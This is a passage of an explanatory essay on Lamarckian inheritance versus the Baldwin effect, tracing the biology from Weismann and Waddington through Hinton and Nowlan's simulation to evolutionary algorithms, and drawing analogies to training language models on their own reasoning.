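# Training models on their own reasoning and search: Lamarckian inheritance or the Baldwin effect?

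## Acquired traits, inherited traits, and their counterparts in a language model

In Lamarckian inheritance, parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives, such as an organ strengthened by use. The Baldwin effect is a rival account of how something learned can become inborn. In this account, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Learning only changes which individuals survive, and so which inherited traits spread.

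Lamarckian inheritance and the Baldwin effect are ideas from nineteenth-century biology, but they also describe a choice in how to train artificial neural networks. Several methods of training a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) start from a behaviour that the model produces only when it tries many options, reasons at length in writing, or follows a prompt that asks for the behaviour. Training then changes the model until it produces the behaviour without this help. Whether this works more like Lamarck's process or Baldwin's affects how quickly a model's dispositions (its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways) can change, and how well anyone can predict the change.

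### Lamarck, Weismann and the proposal of 1896

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist, published his theory of evolution in *Philosophie Zoologique* (1809). He is mostly remembered for two laws, which Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) quote in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*. The law of use and disuse holds that an organ grows with frequent use and wastes away without it. The law of inheritance holds that offspring inherit these gains and losses if both parents have them. The computer scientist Peter Turney gives the usual example in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*: a short-necked animal stretches to reach the leaves of a tall tree, and its offspring are born with slightly longer necks than they would otherwise have had.

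Naturalists widely accepted this for decades. Darwin himself did, though he gave it a smaller part than natural selection. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, in *On Modification and Variation* (1896), set out the objection that turned many of them against it, which came chiefly from the German biologist August Weismann. A fertilised egg gives rise to every cell of the body. Some of those cells are reproductive cells, which carry the line forward, and the rest become muscle, nerve, bone and so on. The germ cells produce the body, but the body does not produce germ cells. If brain tissue contributes nothing to egg or sperm, a habit that the brain acquires has no direct route to the next generation. Weismann left open whether some indirect route existed. He held that the evidence for one was wholly insufficient, and that biologists should not rely on it until better evidence turned up.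 (Work on epigenetics, the transmission of traits between cells with identical genes, has since reopened the question to some degree, as Thomsen and Rasmussen note.)

Selectionists still had to explain why fossils seemed to show species changing steadily in useful directions, and how complex instincts could have begun when a partly formed instinct seems useless. Lamarck's theory could explain both. In 1896 Morgan, the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn independently reached an explanation that was consistent with Weismann's barrier.

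The Baldwin effect begins when conditions change faster than inherited variation can follow. Individuals that can adjust during their own lives survive, and the others die. Some survivors are born with variations in the same direction as the adjustment, which give them a head start and let them adapt further. Over many generations, selection accumulates those variations until the trait appears with little or no adjustment. In *A New Factor in Evolution*, Baldwin (1896) imagined creatures that gripped objects with thumb and fingers on the same side, until a few learned to set the thumb against the fingers. If the new grip mattered enough, young that could not learn it would die. The rest would learn it afresh each generation, so the species could survive for however long the grip took to become an instinct.

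Morgan pictured inherited variations as pendulums, each swinging a little in its own direction, with natural selection damping any that swing too far. Once individuals adjust to new conditions, selection stops damping the one pendulum that swings in the same direction as the adjustment. The result looks exactly like Lamarckian inheritance. Osborn, in *The limits of organic selection* (1897), called it an "apparent but not real transmission of acquired characters".

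Osborn was also the most cautious of the three. Teeth do not adapt during life, and use only wears them down, yet fossil teeth show the same directed change as organs that do adapt. Osborn concluded that "organic selection", Baldwin's name for the process, could not explain all directed change.

The argument also leaves unexplained why an instinct would replace learning that already keeps the animal alive. The usual answer, given in Turney's *How to Shift Bias* (1996), is that learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so in a stable environment an animal born with the behaviour does better than one that has to learn it. According to Le's *Organic Selection and Social Heredity*, this two-phase version, in which learning comes first and instinct then replaces it, owes more to the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson, who coined the term "Baldwin effect" in 1953, than to Baldwin. Computer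 scientists have mostly followed Simpson's version, but the evolutionary biologists Ernst Mayr and Theodosius Dobzhansky doubted its second phase and expected selection to favour flexibility. Baldwin himself emphasised what he called social heredity, the passing on of habits by imitation and teaching, and Le argues that a habit reliably passed on this way need never become innate.

### Waddington's flies

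The geneticist C. H. Waddington tested a closely related idea on fruit flies from a wild Edinburgh strain in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953). The flies' wings have a small crosswise vein near the rear, and at normal temperatures every fly had it. When he heated pupae of a certain age to 40 °C for four hours, about a third of the resulting adults had a gap in the vein or no vein at all.

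Waddington then bred two lines, one only from heated flies that developed a broken vein and the other only from heated flies that did not. In the first line, the share of heated flies with broken veins rose from 34 per cent to over 96 per cent by the eighteenth generation. Selection did not cause all of this rise, because from the fifth generation Waddington treated pupae only at their most sensitive age, and the response jumped in both lines at once.

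In every generation of the responsive line, Waddington raised some flies at normal temperatures. None of these had a broken vein for thirteen generations, but a few did in the fourteenth. By the sixteenth it was 1 to 2 per cent, and by breeding from these he built four lines in which 67 to 95 per cent of flies showed the defect at 25 °C with no heat shock. A trait that had needed a cue now appeared without it, and he named the process genetic assimilation.

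The heat had not introduced the trait into the genes. Waddington pointed out that the lines had responded to selection from the start, so the relevant variation was already present, and that the difference between the lines involved many genes. He had also chosen the broken vein arbitrarily from several deformities that the heat produced, and it did not protect the flies from heat. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* gives a simple model of how the result can arise. In the model, the defect appears when some substance in the pupa exceeds a threshold, and heat lowers that threshold. Breeding from the flies that respond raises the average amount of the substance until some flies exceed even the normal threshold and so show the defect without heat.

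In this model, the trait comes to appear without heat as a by-product of selection for a strong response to heat, which is all that Waddington selected for in the first sixteen generations. A study by Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues, described on the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, repeated the procedure with modern sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive the effect. This qualifies Waddington's view that existing variation was enough. But selection of a new mutation is still very different from parents passing on what they learned to their offspring.

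### Three update rules

Programmers who solve problems by breeding candidate solutions inside a computer have to decide what a candidate passes on. Their options come down to three rules:

- Darwinian: score the variant itself, then keep or discard it.
- Baldwinian: let the variant learn, score the result, but keep the original.
- Lamarckian: let the variant learn, score the result, and keep the learned version.

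Thomsen and Rasmussen's simulation illustrates the difference. Each agent is a string of ones and zeros, as is the environment, and both are ten digits long in the standard setting. An agent's fitness is the share of its digits that match the environment's. Fitter agents gather resources faster and copy themselves sooner. An agent that can learn flips a random digit, then flips it back if it gathers resources more slowly. Each attempt uses up some of its resources.

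If an agent born with six matches learns two more, its daughter is born with eight under the Lamarckian rule. Under the Baldwinian rule, the daughter is born with the original six, barring copying errors, and the two learned matches only help the mother reproduce sooner. A Darwinian agent cannot learn, so it still has six matches when it reproduces.

Copying the learned string back is trivial here because it has the same format as the inherited string. The formats usually differ, and Turney points out that a Lamarckian rule then needs a way to work backwards from the finished organism to the genes that would have produced it. In his own work, the "genes" were settings for a program that builds decision trees, and no known method could recover the settings from a finished tree. He expected this problem to be intractable in general, so he expected Baldwinian methods to be more widely useful.

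### What a language model has in place of genes

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model's context is its input text at any moment, including what it has written itself. An episode is one run on one task, from prompt to final answer.

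Many models work through a problem in intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They can learn a rule from examples in the context, or detect a mistake and try another approach. None of this changes the weights, and the context is lost when the episode ends.

Training is what changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program gives each episode a reward, a number such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then takes a gradient step, a small adjustment of all the weights at once in the direction that most rapidly increases some chosen quantity. In its simplest form the step is

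new weights = old weights + η · R · ∇ log p(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the text the model wrote, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to that text, R is the reward and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how the quantity after it changes as that weight changes. With R fixed at 1, the step is plain imitation of y.

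In a language model, the weights correspond to the genotype, an episode to a lifetime, the model's behaviour after reasoning to the learned phenotype (what the organism becomes through learning), and reward to fitness. This comparison goes beyond anything that interpreters of Lamarck and Baldwin claimed, since they were not writing about language models. In ordinary use something like Weismann's barrier holds, because nothing that happens in an episode reaches the weights. Training crosses this barrier by design, because a gradient step on the text of an episode changes the weights. The step also does roughly what Turney thought intractable, which is to work back from a behaviour to a change in the weights that makes the behaviour more likely.

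The weak point in the comparison is that evolution needs a population, and training usually has none. Developers update one set of weights over many steps, without adding or removing models along the way. Thomsen and Rasmussen warn that outside biology, the things that evolve may not replicate. Their example is the software in a self-driving car, which they class as Lamarckian and which the maker can revise at any time.

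A strict Baldwinian rule needs a population of variants whose weights differ. The many episodes that a developer samples from one model don't provide this, because they all come from the same weights. They are like the lives of identical twins. A breeder gains nothing by picking the most successful twin, since all of them carry the same genes, and a strict Baldwinian rule applied to the episodes would likewise change nothing. When training on episodes from a single set of weights does change the model, something from the episodes themselves must have gone into the update, and that looks Lamarckian.

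This leaves some doubt, because in the simplest reward-based training, y is text that the old weights already had some chance of producing, so the step also resembles selection among existing possibilities. Turney also suggested that the Baldwin effect may not require evolution, only two related searches running at once, though he left the exact conditions as an open problem. The cost of learning has a counterpart in the computing time that long reasoning traces use, but this creates pressure towards shorter traces only if the developer includes it in the reward.

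### Four questions for each case

Whether a training method is called Lamarckian or Baldwinian matters less than what is inherited, what is acquired, and how it is acquired. What is inherited is whatever persists from one episode or generation to the next. In a language model this is usually the weights, but saved prompts and notes can also persist, somewhat like Baldwin's social heredity. A model can acquire traits through search, reasoning, a prompt, or feedback.

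An update can use the content of what was learned or only its score. Turney illustrates the difference with a program that sorts items into ten classes and puts one in class 3 when it belongs in class 8. Feedback that gives the right class leaves one possibility, while feedback that the choice was wrong leaves nine. The difference can be far larger for language models, because a reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens while its reward is a single number.

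A rule that copies content can pass on a lesson in one generation, but with a rule that uses only scores, suitable variants have to appear and spread first. Waddington's first unheated fly with a broken vein took fourteen generations to appear. Predictability is harder to judge. Waddington could steer the visible trait, but he thought another stock of flies might well develop the same broken vein through quite different genes. Even the visible trait did not always change as he intended. In the line he bred against the response, the share of heated flies with broken veins fell to 7 per cent, rose back to 27 per cent and then fell again, and he could not explain why.

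## Hinton and Nowlan's simulation of learning and evolution

For ninety years, nobody seems to have calculated how large the Baldwin effect could be. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan then wrote a small program to do so. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) argued from the results that learning can greatly speed up evolution even when parents pass on nothing they learned. Most later work on the effect in computer science starts from this program, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

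### The model

Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and each connection has its own gene. The gene comes in three forms, or alleles. A 1 means the connection is present, and a 0 means it is absent. A ? gives the connection a switch that the organism can open or close during its life.

Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible patterns of connections is useful, and all the others are equally useless. For simplicity, later authors treat 1 as the correct setting for every connection and 0 as a mistake. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so without learning, selection cannot favor organisms that are closer to the correct pattern. Hinton and Nowlan compare the good network to a needle in a haystack.

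In the model, an organism learns by setting all its switches at random on each trial. If this produces the good network, it stops and keeps those settings. Otherwise it guesses again, having learned nothing from the failure. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, restates the settings. There were 1,000 organisms, and each had up to 1,000 trials. In the first generation each gene had a 25 per cent chance of being 1, a 25 per cent chance of being 0 and a 50 per cent chance of being ?. Fitness was

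F = 1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials left when the organism succeeded. An organism born with all 20 connections correct therefore scored 20, one that never succeeded scored 1, and each trial used up 0.019 of fitness.

A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds strings of symbols, then produced the next generation. It picked parents with a probability proportional to their fitness, cut both parents' strings at the same random point, and joined the front of one to the back of the other. There was no mutation. Offspring inherited a parent's ? as a ?, whatever setting the parent had found for that switch.

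Offspring therefore inherit a string of alleles, not the switch settings their parents acquired. Selection uses only the score. The number of trials left indicates that an organism was near the good network, but not which switches it had to close. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this is enough to guide the search, just as someone looking for a needle in a haystack does far better with a helper who says when the needle is near, even if the helper says nothing else.

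### How the population finds the network

The chance that a first-generation organism has no 0 is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. Only about three of the first thousand organisms can therefore succeed, and the rest use all their trials without success. Those three have about 13 open switches to set by learning, compared with 10 for the average organism, because a gene that is not 0 is twice as likely to be ? as 1.

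An organism with k open switches and no 0 has a chance of 2^−k of guessing correctly on any one trial. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 trials is

1 − (1 − 2^−k)^1000

The table gives this chance for several values of k, with the expected fitness that Harvey calculated.

| Open switches (k) | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.11 |
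| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.39 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | no learning needed | 20.00 |

The single spike of fitness now has a slope leading up to it. An organism with 13 switches is slightly better off than one with 14, and one with 10 is much better off than one with 13.

Harvey averaged over all possible numbers of switches and found that a random first-generation organism has a 0.000558 chance of succeeding. By this calculation, 57 per cent of runs begin with no winners. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, had expected about two winners in the first generation. Assuming that organisms without a 0 have ten switches, the population's average, gives that figure, but they have about 13.

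Winners make little difference at first. Almost every possible mate has several 0s, so most of a winner's offspring cannot succeed. But winners breed more often than the others, and 0s slowly become rarer. Belew found that the population improves rapidly once two winners mate and have offspring without 0s, which then breed with one another. The timing varies a lot from run to run. In Harvey's runs, very fit organisms typically emerged between generations 5 and 15, and at least half of the population's genes typically came from the first winner within ten generations of its appearance. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s have gone by about the twentieth generation.

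Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms is 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would be expected to need. Learning reduces the number of organisms needed, but each organism makes up to 1,000 guesses, so the total number of guesses still runs into the millions. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a learning trial can be almost as useful to the search as a whole new organism and takes much less time and energy.

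### Why the question marks persist

Going from ten open switches to five raises expected fitness from 7.9 to 19.4. Going from five to none adds only 0.6, because an organism with five open switches needs an average of 32 guesses. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that this leaves very little selection pressure to make the last few connections innate. In their graph, the share of ? alleles levels off at about 45 per cent.

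Belew repeated the simulation and found that about 30 per cent of alleles were still ? after 500 generations. He thought that selection was removing them extremely slowly. Harvey showed that in most runs the ?s never disappear. He ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations, and the final share of ? alleles ranged from 6 to 20 per cent. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one of the 20 positions had become ? in every organism, and without mutation a 1 can never return to such a position.

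Part of the cause is genetic drift, the random change in an allele's share of a finite population. Drift outweighs selection when 2sN is much smaller than 1, where N is the number of organisms and s is the proportional gain in fitness from replacing one ? with a 1. With four ?s left, s is about 0.008 and 2sN is about 15, so selection should outweigh drift. Yet one of the 20 runs ended with ? fixed at four positions.

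Harvey's explanation is that the damage happens earlier, while selection is strong. The first winner's genes spread through the population very quickly, and its ?s spread along with its 1s. By the time selection weakens, nearly every organism has a ? at some of those positions, and drift does the rest. Which positions these are depends on the accidental make-up of one early organism. An observer could therefore predict that the population will come to produce the good network, but not which parts of it will be innate. (Harvey could not account for the original 45 per cent, and suggested that the hand-drawn graph might be only a rough indication.)

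Houghton found a similar plateau when he replaced learning with cooperation. Each of his organisms' 20 genes was either a 1 or a 0, and the organisms met in random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each gene, at least one member had a 1. The average number of 1s rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then only slowly towards 20, because a group whose members have 16 each already succeeds 97 per cent of the time. When Houghton also favoured any member that had all 20 by itself, the average rose rapidly to 20. Learning and cooperation both help a population acquire most of the right genes, but they also weaken selection for the rest, unless needing that help is itself a disadvantage.

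### Learning speeds evolution, and its cost favours instinct

Turney distinguishes two aspects of the Baldwin effect. Learning can speed up evolution, but it also has drawbacks that favour instinct in a stable environment. Turney complains that computer scientists have concentrated on the first aspect.

In Hinton and Nowlan's fitness formula, an organism that learns the good network scores far more than one that never finds it, so selection favors genotypes that make learning it more likely. Each learning trial also lowers the score by 0.019. This penalty is the only reason selection favors a 1 over a ? once success is certain.

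Turney attaches conditions to both. Learning turns a spike in the fitness landscape into a slope only if small genetic changes usually make small changes to the organism. Otherwise, an organism that nearly has the right behaviour may not be genetically close to one that has it from birth. If the landscape is already smooth, learning may add little, and it sometimes slows evolution.

Learning is risky as well as slow. An animal that has not yet learned to defend itself is easy to kill, and an unlucky one may never have the experiences it needs to learn. Evolution therefore keeps adjusting the balance between learning and instinct as conditions change, and the shift from learned to innate behavior that Baldwin described is only one possible result.

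### Recognising success

In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan point out that their organisms must be able to recognise the good network when they find it. An organism that couldn't do this, or at least tell when its settings had improved, would not know when to stop guessing. Recognition therefore has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. They add that some traits now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors pursued by learning.

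Belew thought this sounded almost Lamarckian, and perhaps absurd if it meant that an organism could inspect its own wiring. He found it much more reasonable that an organism could recognise a good result. But real animals rarely recognise fitness itself. Turney notes that animals can't easily work out whether an action will lead to more descendants, so they pursue simpler goals, such as eating sweet, fatty food. Whether these goals serve fitness depends on the environment.

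The simulation avoids this difficulty because organisms recognise the right network perfectly, and the network that makes them stop guessing is also the one that raises their fitness. In nature, animals can settle for something that doesn't raise their fitness, and selection then acts against those that do. A training method for a language model also needs some way to recognise success, such as a program that checks answers. If the same check decides both which attempt to keep and which behaviour to reward, no separate selection corrects its mistakes.

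### The inversion problem

Hinton and Nowlan's second remark is about what a Lamarckian version would require. It would be easy in their own model, because an organism that found the good network could replace each of its ?s with the setting that worked and then pass on only 1s.

The Lamarckian version is easy only because learning and evolution act on the same 20 connections. Hinton and Nowlan point out that the Baldwin effect would still occur if each gene instead influenced the probabilities of many connections. Lamarckian inheritance would then require working out which genetic changes would produce the learned behaviour, which means inverting the function that leads from genes, through development and learning, to the finished organism. That function is complicated, non-linear and partly random, so the calculation is very hard even when the desired behaviour is known.

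Turney met the same problem with his decision trees. A Baldwinian process avoids it because selection needs only a score for each organism.

For neural networks, gradient descent avoids much of the problem by calculating a small useful change to the weights instead of a full inverse. Hinton helped introduce backpropagation, the standard way of computing such changes, to a wide audience in 1986. The 1987 paper cites that work only as an example of a better way for an organism to learn during its life, and does not suggest using backpropagation to change what the organism inherits.

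### Could evolution have managed without learning?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved their problem. They explained that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes, so it would leave fewer than one perfect offspring on average. The biologist John Maynard Smith agreed in a commentary in *Nature* the same year, but expected a large asexual population, whose offspring are copies of their parents, to succeed.

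Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that the explanation is wrong. When a perfect organism mates with one whose genes are random 1s and 0s, an offspring that takes only its last gene from the random parent has a 1/2 chance of being perfect. If it takes the last two, the chance is 1/4, and so on. The average over the 19 possible cutting points is about 1/19. But a perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it mates about 20 times for every mating of an ordinary one. It can therefore expect about 20/19 perfect offspring, or about two counting the matings in which it is the second parent, so once a perfect organism appears, its kind should multiply.

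They then ran the simulation with 1,000 organisms, no ? alleles and an even mix of 1s and 0s. The perfect string took over the whole population within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. From more and longer runs, they estimated that the probability of a takeover was 0.172 and that successful runs took 174 generations on average. With 100,000 organisms, the average fell to 28 generations, about as fast as Hinton and Nowlan's learners.

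A thousand learners make up to a million guesses per generation and do about as well as 100,000 organisms that cannot learn. By this estimate, one new organism is worth about ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan's "almost as helpful" therefore overstated the value of a guess, but learning is still more efficient when a guess takes less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce an organism.

Santos and colleagues also corrected an earlier mathematical argument for learning. Fontanari and Meir analysed asexual populations in 1990, using an equation that in effect reshuffled all the genes at random in every generation. Under this equation, the perfect string would need about 520 million generations to take over an infinite population that starts with 25 per cent 1s. Without the reshuffling, it would need 15. Those 15 generations cover only the spread of the string, because an infinite population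 contains some perfect organisms from the start, while a real population would also have to find the string.

Santos and colleagues concluded that Hinton and Nowlan had shown how the Baldwin effect could happen, but that the problem in the simulation did not require it. They did not claim that the effect is unlikely in nature, which they considered an empirical question.

### What the original runs showed

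The strongest reply came from two of the critics, Fontanari and Santos (2017). In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, they pointed out that the earlier test had started with 50 per cent 1s, whereas Hinton and Nowlan started with 25 per cent. They estimated that with Hinton and Nowlan's mix and no learning, the perfect string has about a one in ten million chance of taking over. They extrapolated this figure from a curve fitted to easier cases, because the event is too rare to observe directly. With learning, the probability was 0.167, about a million times higher.

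The fairer comparison depends on what happens to a ? in an organism that cannot learn. If each ? becomes a fixed setting chosen at random, half of the ?s become 1s and the population starts with 50 per cent 1s, as in the 2014 test. If a ? is useless, the population starts with 25 per cent 1s. Hinton and Nowlan's own standard of comparison, a search through 2^20 patterns, fits the first reading better. On that reading, learning made the perfect string no more likely to take over (the probability was 0.167 with learning and 0.172 without), and successful runs took far longer, averaging 2,026 generations with learning and 174 without.

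Populations with and without learning also fail differently, which those probabilities don't show. A learning population that fails to fix all 20 1s has usually fixed some ?s instead, and its members can still find the good network within a few guesses. When a population without learning fails, none of its organisms has the good network. Learning therefore helped populations acquire the behaviour much more than it helped make all of it innate.

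Fontanari and Santos made a related criticism of the original runs. They argued that a graph in which 0s vanish and ?s remain shows only that evolution favours the ability to learn, and that a demonstration of the Baldwin effect has to follow the population until the ?s have gone too. That requirement seems too strict. If selection had merely removed the 0s, a third of the remaining alleles would have been 1s and two-thirds ?s. But 1s made up about 55 per cent in the original graph, 70 per cent in Belew's version and at least 80 per cent in Harvey's. Selection had replaced many learned connections with innate ones, although it rarely replaced them all.

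Their longer runs also showed how the number of learning trials affects the outcome. If organisms have very few trials, hardly any succeed and learning doesn't guide evolution. If they have very many, each trial reduces fitness so little that a ? is almost as good as a 1. For 20 genes, the probability of a fully innate solution was highest at roughly 250 trials, a quarter of the number that Hinton and Nowlan used.

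When Fontanari and Santos let each organism inherit its own maximum number of trials, selection favoured high numbers over this middle value, even though high numbers made a fully innate solution less likely. This is partly because of the fitness formula, in which each guess lowers fitness by less when the maximum is higher. Still, the result shows that selection for good learners can make instinct less likely to replace learning.

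Hinton and Nowlan limited their claim to problems that are hard to search without learning. They wrote that the Baldwin effect is of little interest to biologists if natural traits can usually improve in small steps that are each useful. Fontanari and Santos think complex organs did evolve in such steps, and doubt that nature has structures that are useless until complete.

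## Evolutionary algorithms that keep or discard what was learned

Hinton and Nowlan never ran a Lamarckian version of their simulation, but other researchers have since compared the Lamarckian and Baldwinian rules on the same problems. In most of these comparisons, learning is a local search. The program makes small changes to a candidate solution, such as flipping one digit, keeps those that raise the score, and stops when no single change helps. It has then reached a local optimum, which may be much worse than the best possible solution, the global optimum.

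*Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization* (Whitley, Gordon and Mathias, 1994) found that the Lamarckian rule was often faster, but the Baldwinian rule was more reliable on deceptive problems, where steps towards the best solution lower the score. On some functions, the Baldwinian version reached the global optimum, while the Lamarckian version and a version without learning settled on the same local optimum.

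Their mathematical analysis covered only the 16 possible strings of four binary digits, and each string learned by taking a single uphill step. It also assumed an infinite population, so, like Fontanari and Meir's equation, it leaves out the time a real population would need to find the best string. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), a study of robot evolution, reviews later work with a similar pattern, in which Lamarckian methods improve quickly but risk settling on a local optimum, and results differ between domains.

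### Two problems on graphs

Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, compared the rules on a much larger scale, using two problems about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The maximum independent set problem is to choose as many vertices as possible with no two sharing an edge. The maximum cut problem is to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A candidate solution to either problem is a string with one binary digit per vertex.

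The program starts with a population of random strings. In each generation it makes offspring by mutating one parent or a mixture of two. Mutation flips each digit of a string of length n with probability 1/n, so it changes one digit on average. The Lamarckian and Baldwinian versions also run a local search on each offspring before scoring it. They differ only in that the Lamarckian version stores the improved string and the Baldwinian version stores the original. The fittest parents and offspring survive.

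Each run was limited to 40,000 fitness evaluations. Benito and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each rule, then tested each rule on six sets of 7,500 graphs. The table gives average scores for the three sets of large graphs (700 to 1,200 vertices), which differ in the random process that generated them.

| Problem and type of graph | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian | Specialised solver |
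|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, Erdős–Rényi | 30.7 | 37.8 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Independent set, Barabási–Albert | 405.7 | 429.0 | 433.6 | 433.8 |
| Independent set, RB | 31.2 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Maximum cut, Erdős–Rényi | 23,549 | 23,862 | 23,857 | 23,884 |
| Maximum cut, Barabási–Albert | 1,186 | 1,248 | 1,248 | 1,260 |
| Maximum cut, RB | 31,623 | 32,001 | 32,001 | 33,914 |

On independent set, the Baldwinian version beat the Lamarckian one on five of the six sets of graphs. On maximum cut, the two nearly tied. A mixed version stored the improved string only some of the time. It did best with a storage rate of 15 per cent on independent set and usually 90 per cent on maximum cut, so the best mix was mostly close to whichever pure rule suited the problem.

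The two problems also differed in what counted as learning. For maximum cut, the program ran a true local search and stopped only when no single move improved the cut. For independent set, it only repaired offspring containing vertices that shared an edge, repeatedly removing the vertex with the most conflicts until no conflicts remained. It never tried to add a vertex. The Baldwinian advantage appeared only on independent set, which lacked a proper local search, so the experiment cannot show whether the problem or the repair step was responsible. The repair step could plausibly matter a lot, because the Lamarckian version deletes the removed vertices from the stored string, while the Baldwinian version keeps them, and some may fit in a later offspring. A search that could also add vertices might recover many of them for the Lamarckian version too.

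The budget also left out the time spent on learning, because each offspring counted once however long its local search took. On the large RB graphs, an independent-set run took 19.7 seconds under the Baldwinian rule and 3.4 seconds under the Lamarckian rule. A Lamarckian offspring starts close to a solution that local search has already improved, so it needs little further search, while a Baldwinian offspring has to relearn most of what its parent learned.

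### Loss of diversity

Local search can turn many different strings into the same local optimum. The Lamarckian rule stores several copies of that optimum, while the Baldwinian rule stores the different strings that led to it. Benito and colleagues measured diversity as the average number of digits that differ between two members of the population. Diversity stayed higher under the Baldwinian rule throughout the runs.

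On the independent set problem, Darwinian populations were more diverse than Lamarckian ones but scored lower. Which version found more distinct best solutions per run depended on the problem. For independent set on large Erdős–Rényi graphs, the Baldwinian version found 95 on average and the Lamarckian 24. For maximum cut on large Barabási–Albert graphs, the Lamarckian version found about 27,500 and the Baldwinian about 2,250, even though the Lamarckian population was much more uniform at any one time. A uniform population can evidently still move through many solutions if they lie close together.

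### How storing a local optimum traps the search

Benito and colleagues also proved a theorem about a problem in which the Lamarckian rule does get trapped. It divides a string of n digits into blocks of length k and reads them from left to right. Its score is

k × (number of all-1 blocks at the start) + (k − 1 − number of 1s in the next block)

and digits after that next block count for nothing. The problem is deceptive because an unfinished block scores best when it is all 0s, although the goal is to make it all 1s.

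The theorem concerns a simplified program with one parent and one offspring per round. The offspring replaces the parent if its score is at least as high. The table shows what the current block adds to the score when k is 3 and all earlier blocks are complete.

| Current block | Score without learning | Block after local search | Score after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 000 | 2 |
| One 1, such as 001 | 1 | 000 | 2 |
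| Two 1s, such as 011 | 0 | 111 | at least 3 |
| 111 | at least 3 | 111 | at least 3 |

If the parent has 000, the Darwinian program rejects any offspring with one or two 1s, because it scores lower. The program can move away from 000 only through a mutation that flips all three digits at once.

The Lamarckian program needs only two flips at once, because local search makes the third. But if mutation produces 001, local search changes it back to 000 and the program stores 000, so it can never build on a single correct flip.

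The Baldwinian program also gives 001 a score of 2, because local search leads from there to 000. This equals the parent's score, so 001 can replace the parent, and the program stores 001 unchanged. A later mutation can flip a second digit to give 011, which scores at least 3, and from then on the program rejects any return to 000.

In a 300-digit string, ignoring mutations outside the block, completing the block takes an average of about 27 million rounds for the Darwinian program, 30,000 for the Lamarckian and 300 for the Baldwinian. The Baldwinian figure allows for 001 changing back to 000 by chance.

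In general, the Darwinian program has to flip k digits at once and the Lamarckian one k − 1, while the Baldwinian one can flip them one at a time. The number of blocks that can cause this delay grows in proportion to n. For a fixed k, the expected number of rounds therefore grows as n^(k+1) for the Darwinian program, n^k for the Lamarckian one and n^2 for the Baldwinian one.

Learning flattens a slope that leads away from the solution here, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation it created a slope towards the solution. Chance mutations can then cross the flat region and reach the solution. The Baldwinian program only needs to be able to store a string that isn't yet any better than the one it replaces. It has only one parent, so it doesn't need a diverse population for this.

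### Counting the cost of learning

Local search makes each round longer. In the simplest version, each step of the search evaluates all n possible single-digit changes. A Lamarckian offspring usually differs from a local optimum by only a digit or so, so its search takes a small number of steps that doesn't grow with n. Each round therefore takes about n evaluations, and the whole run takes about n^(k+1), the same order as for the Darwinian program.

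The Baldwinian program needs many more evaluations. With blocks of length 3, the patterns 111, 110, 101 and 011 all score the same after local search, so selection doesn't favor any of them. In the long run, about three-quarters of the blocks that count as complete still contain a 0, and local search has to correct each of them again in every round. Hinton and Nowlan's question marks persisted for a similar reason, although their formula included a small penalty for learning, which is absent here. The number of corrections per round grows in proportion to n, and each takes n evaluations, so a round takes about n^2 evaluations and the whole run about n^4.

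| Rule | Evaluations | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | n^(k+1) | n^3 | n^4 | n^5 |
| Lamarckian | n^(k+1) | n^3 | n^4 | n^5 |
| Baldwinian | n^4 | n^4 | n^4 | n^4 |

The Baldwinian program is therefore slower for blocks of two, about equally fast for blocks of three, and faster for blocks of four or more. A programmer who understands the problem can often reduce the computation that local search needs. This would speed up the Lamarckian program by a factor of n at most, so the Baldwinian program would still be faster for blocks of five or more, even without a similar reduction.

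### When the environment changes

A learned trait may stop being useful when conditions change, and findings differ on how much this harms Lamarckian populations. According to teaching slides from the Swiss university EPFL, Lamarckian evolution can get stuck in local minima in changing environments. The slides cite Sasaki and Tokoro's *Adaptation toward Changing Environments* (1997) and a longer study from 1999.

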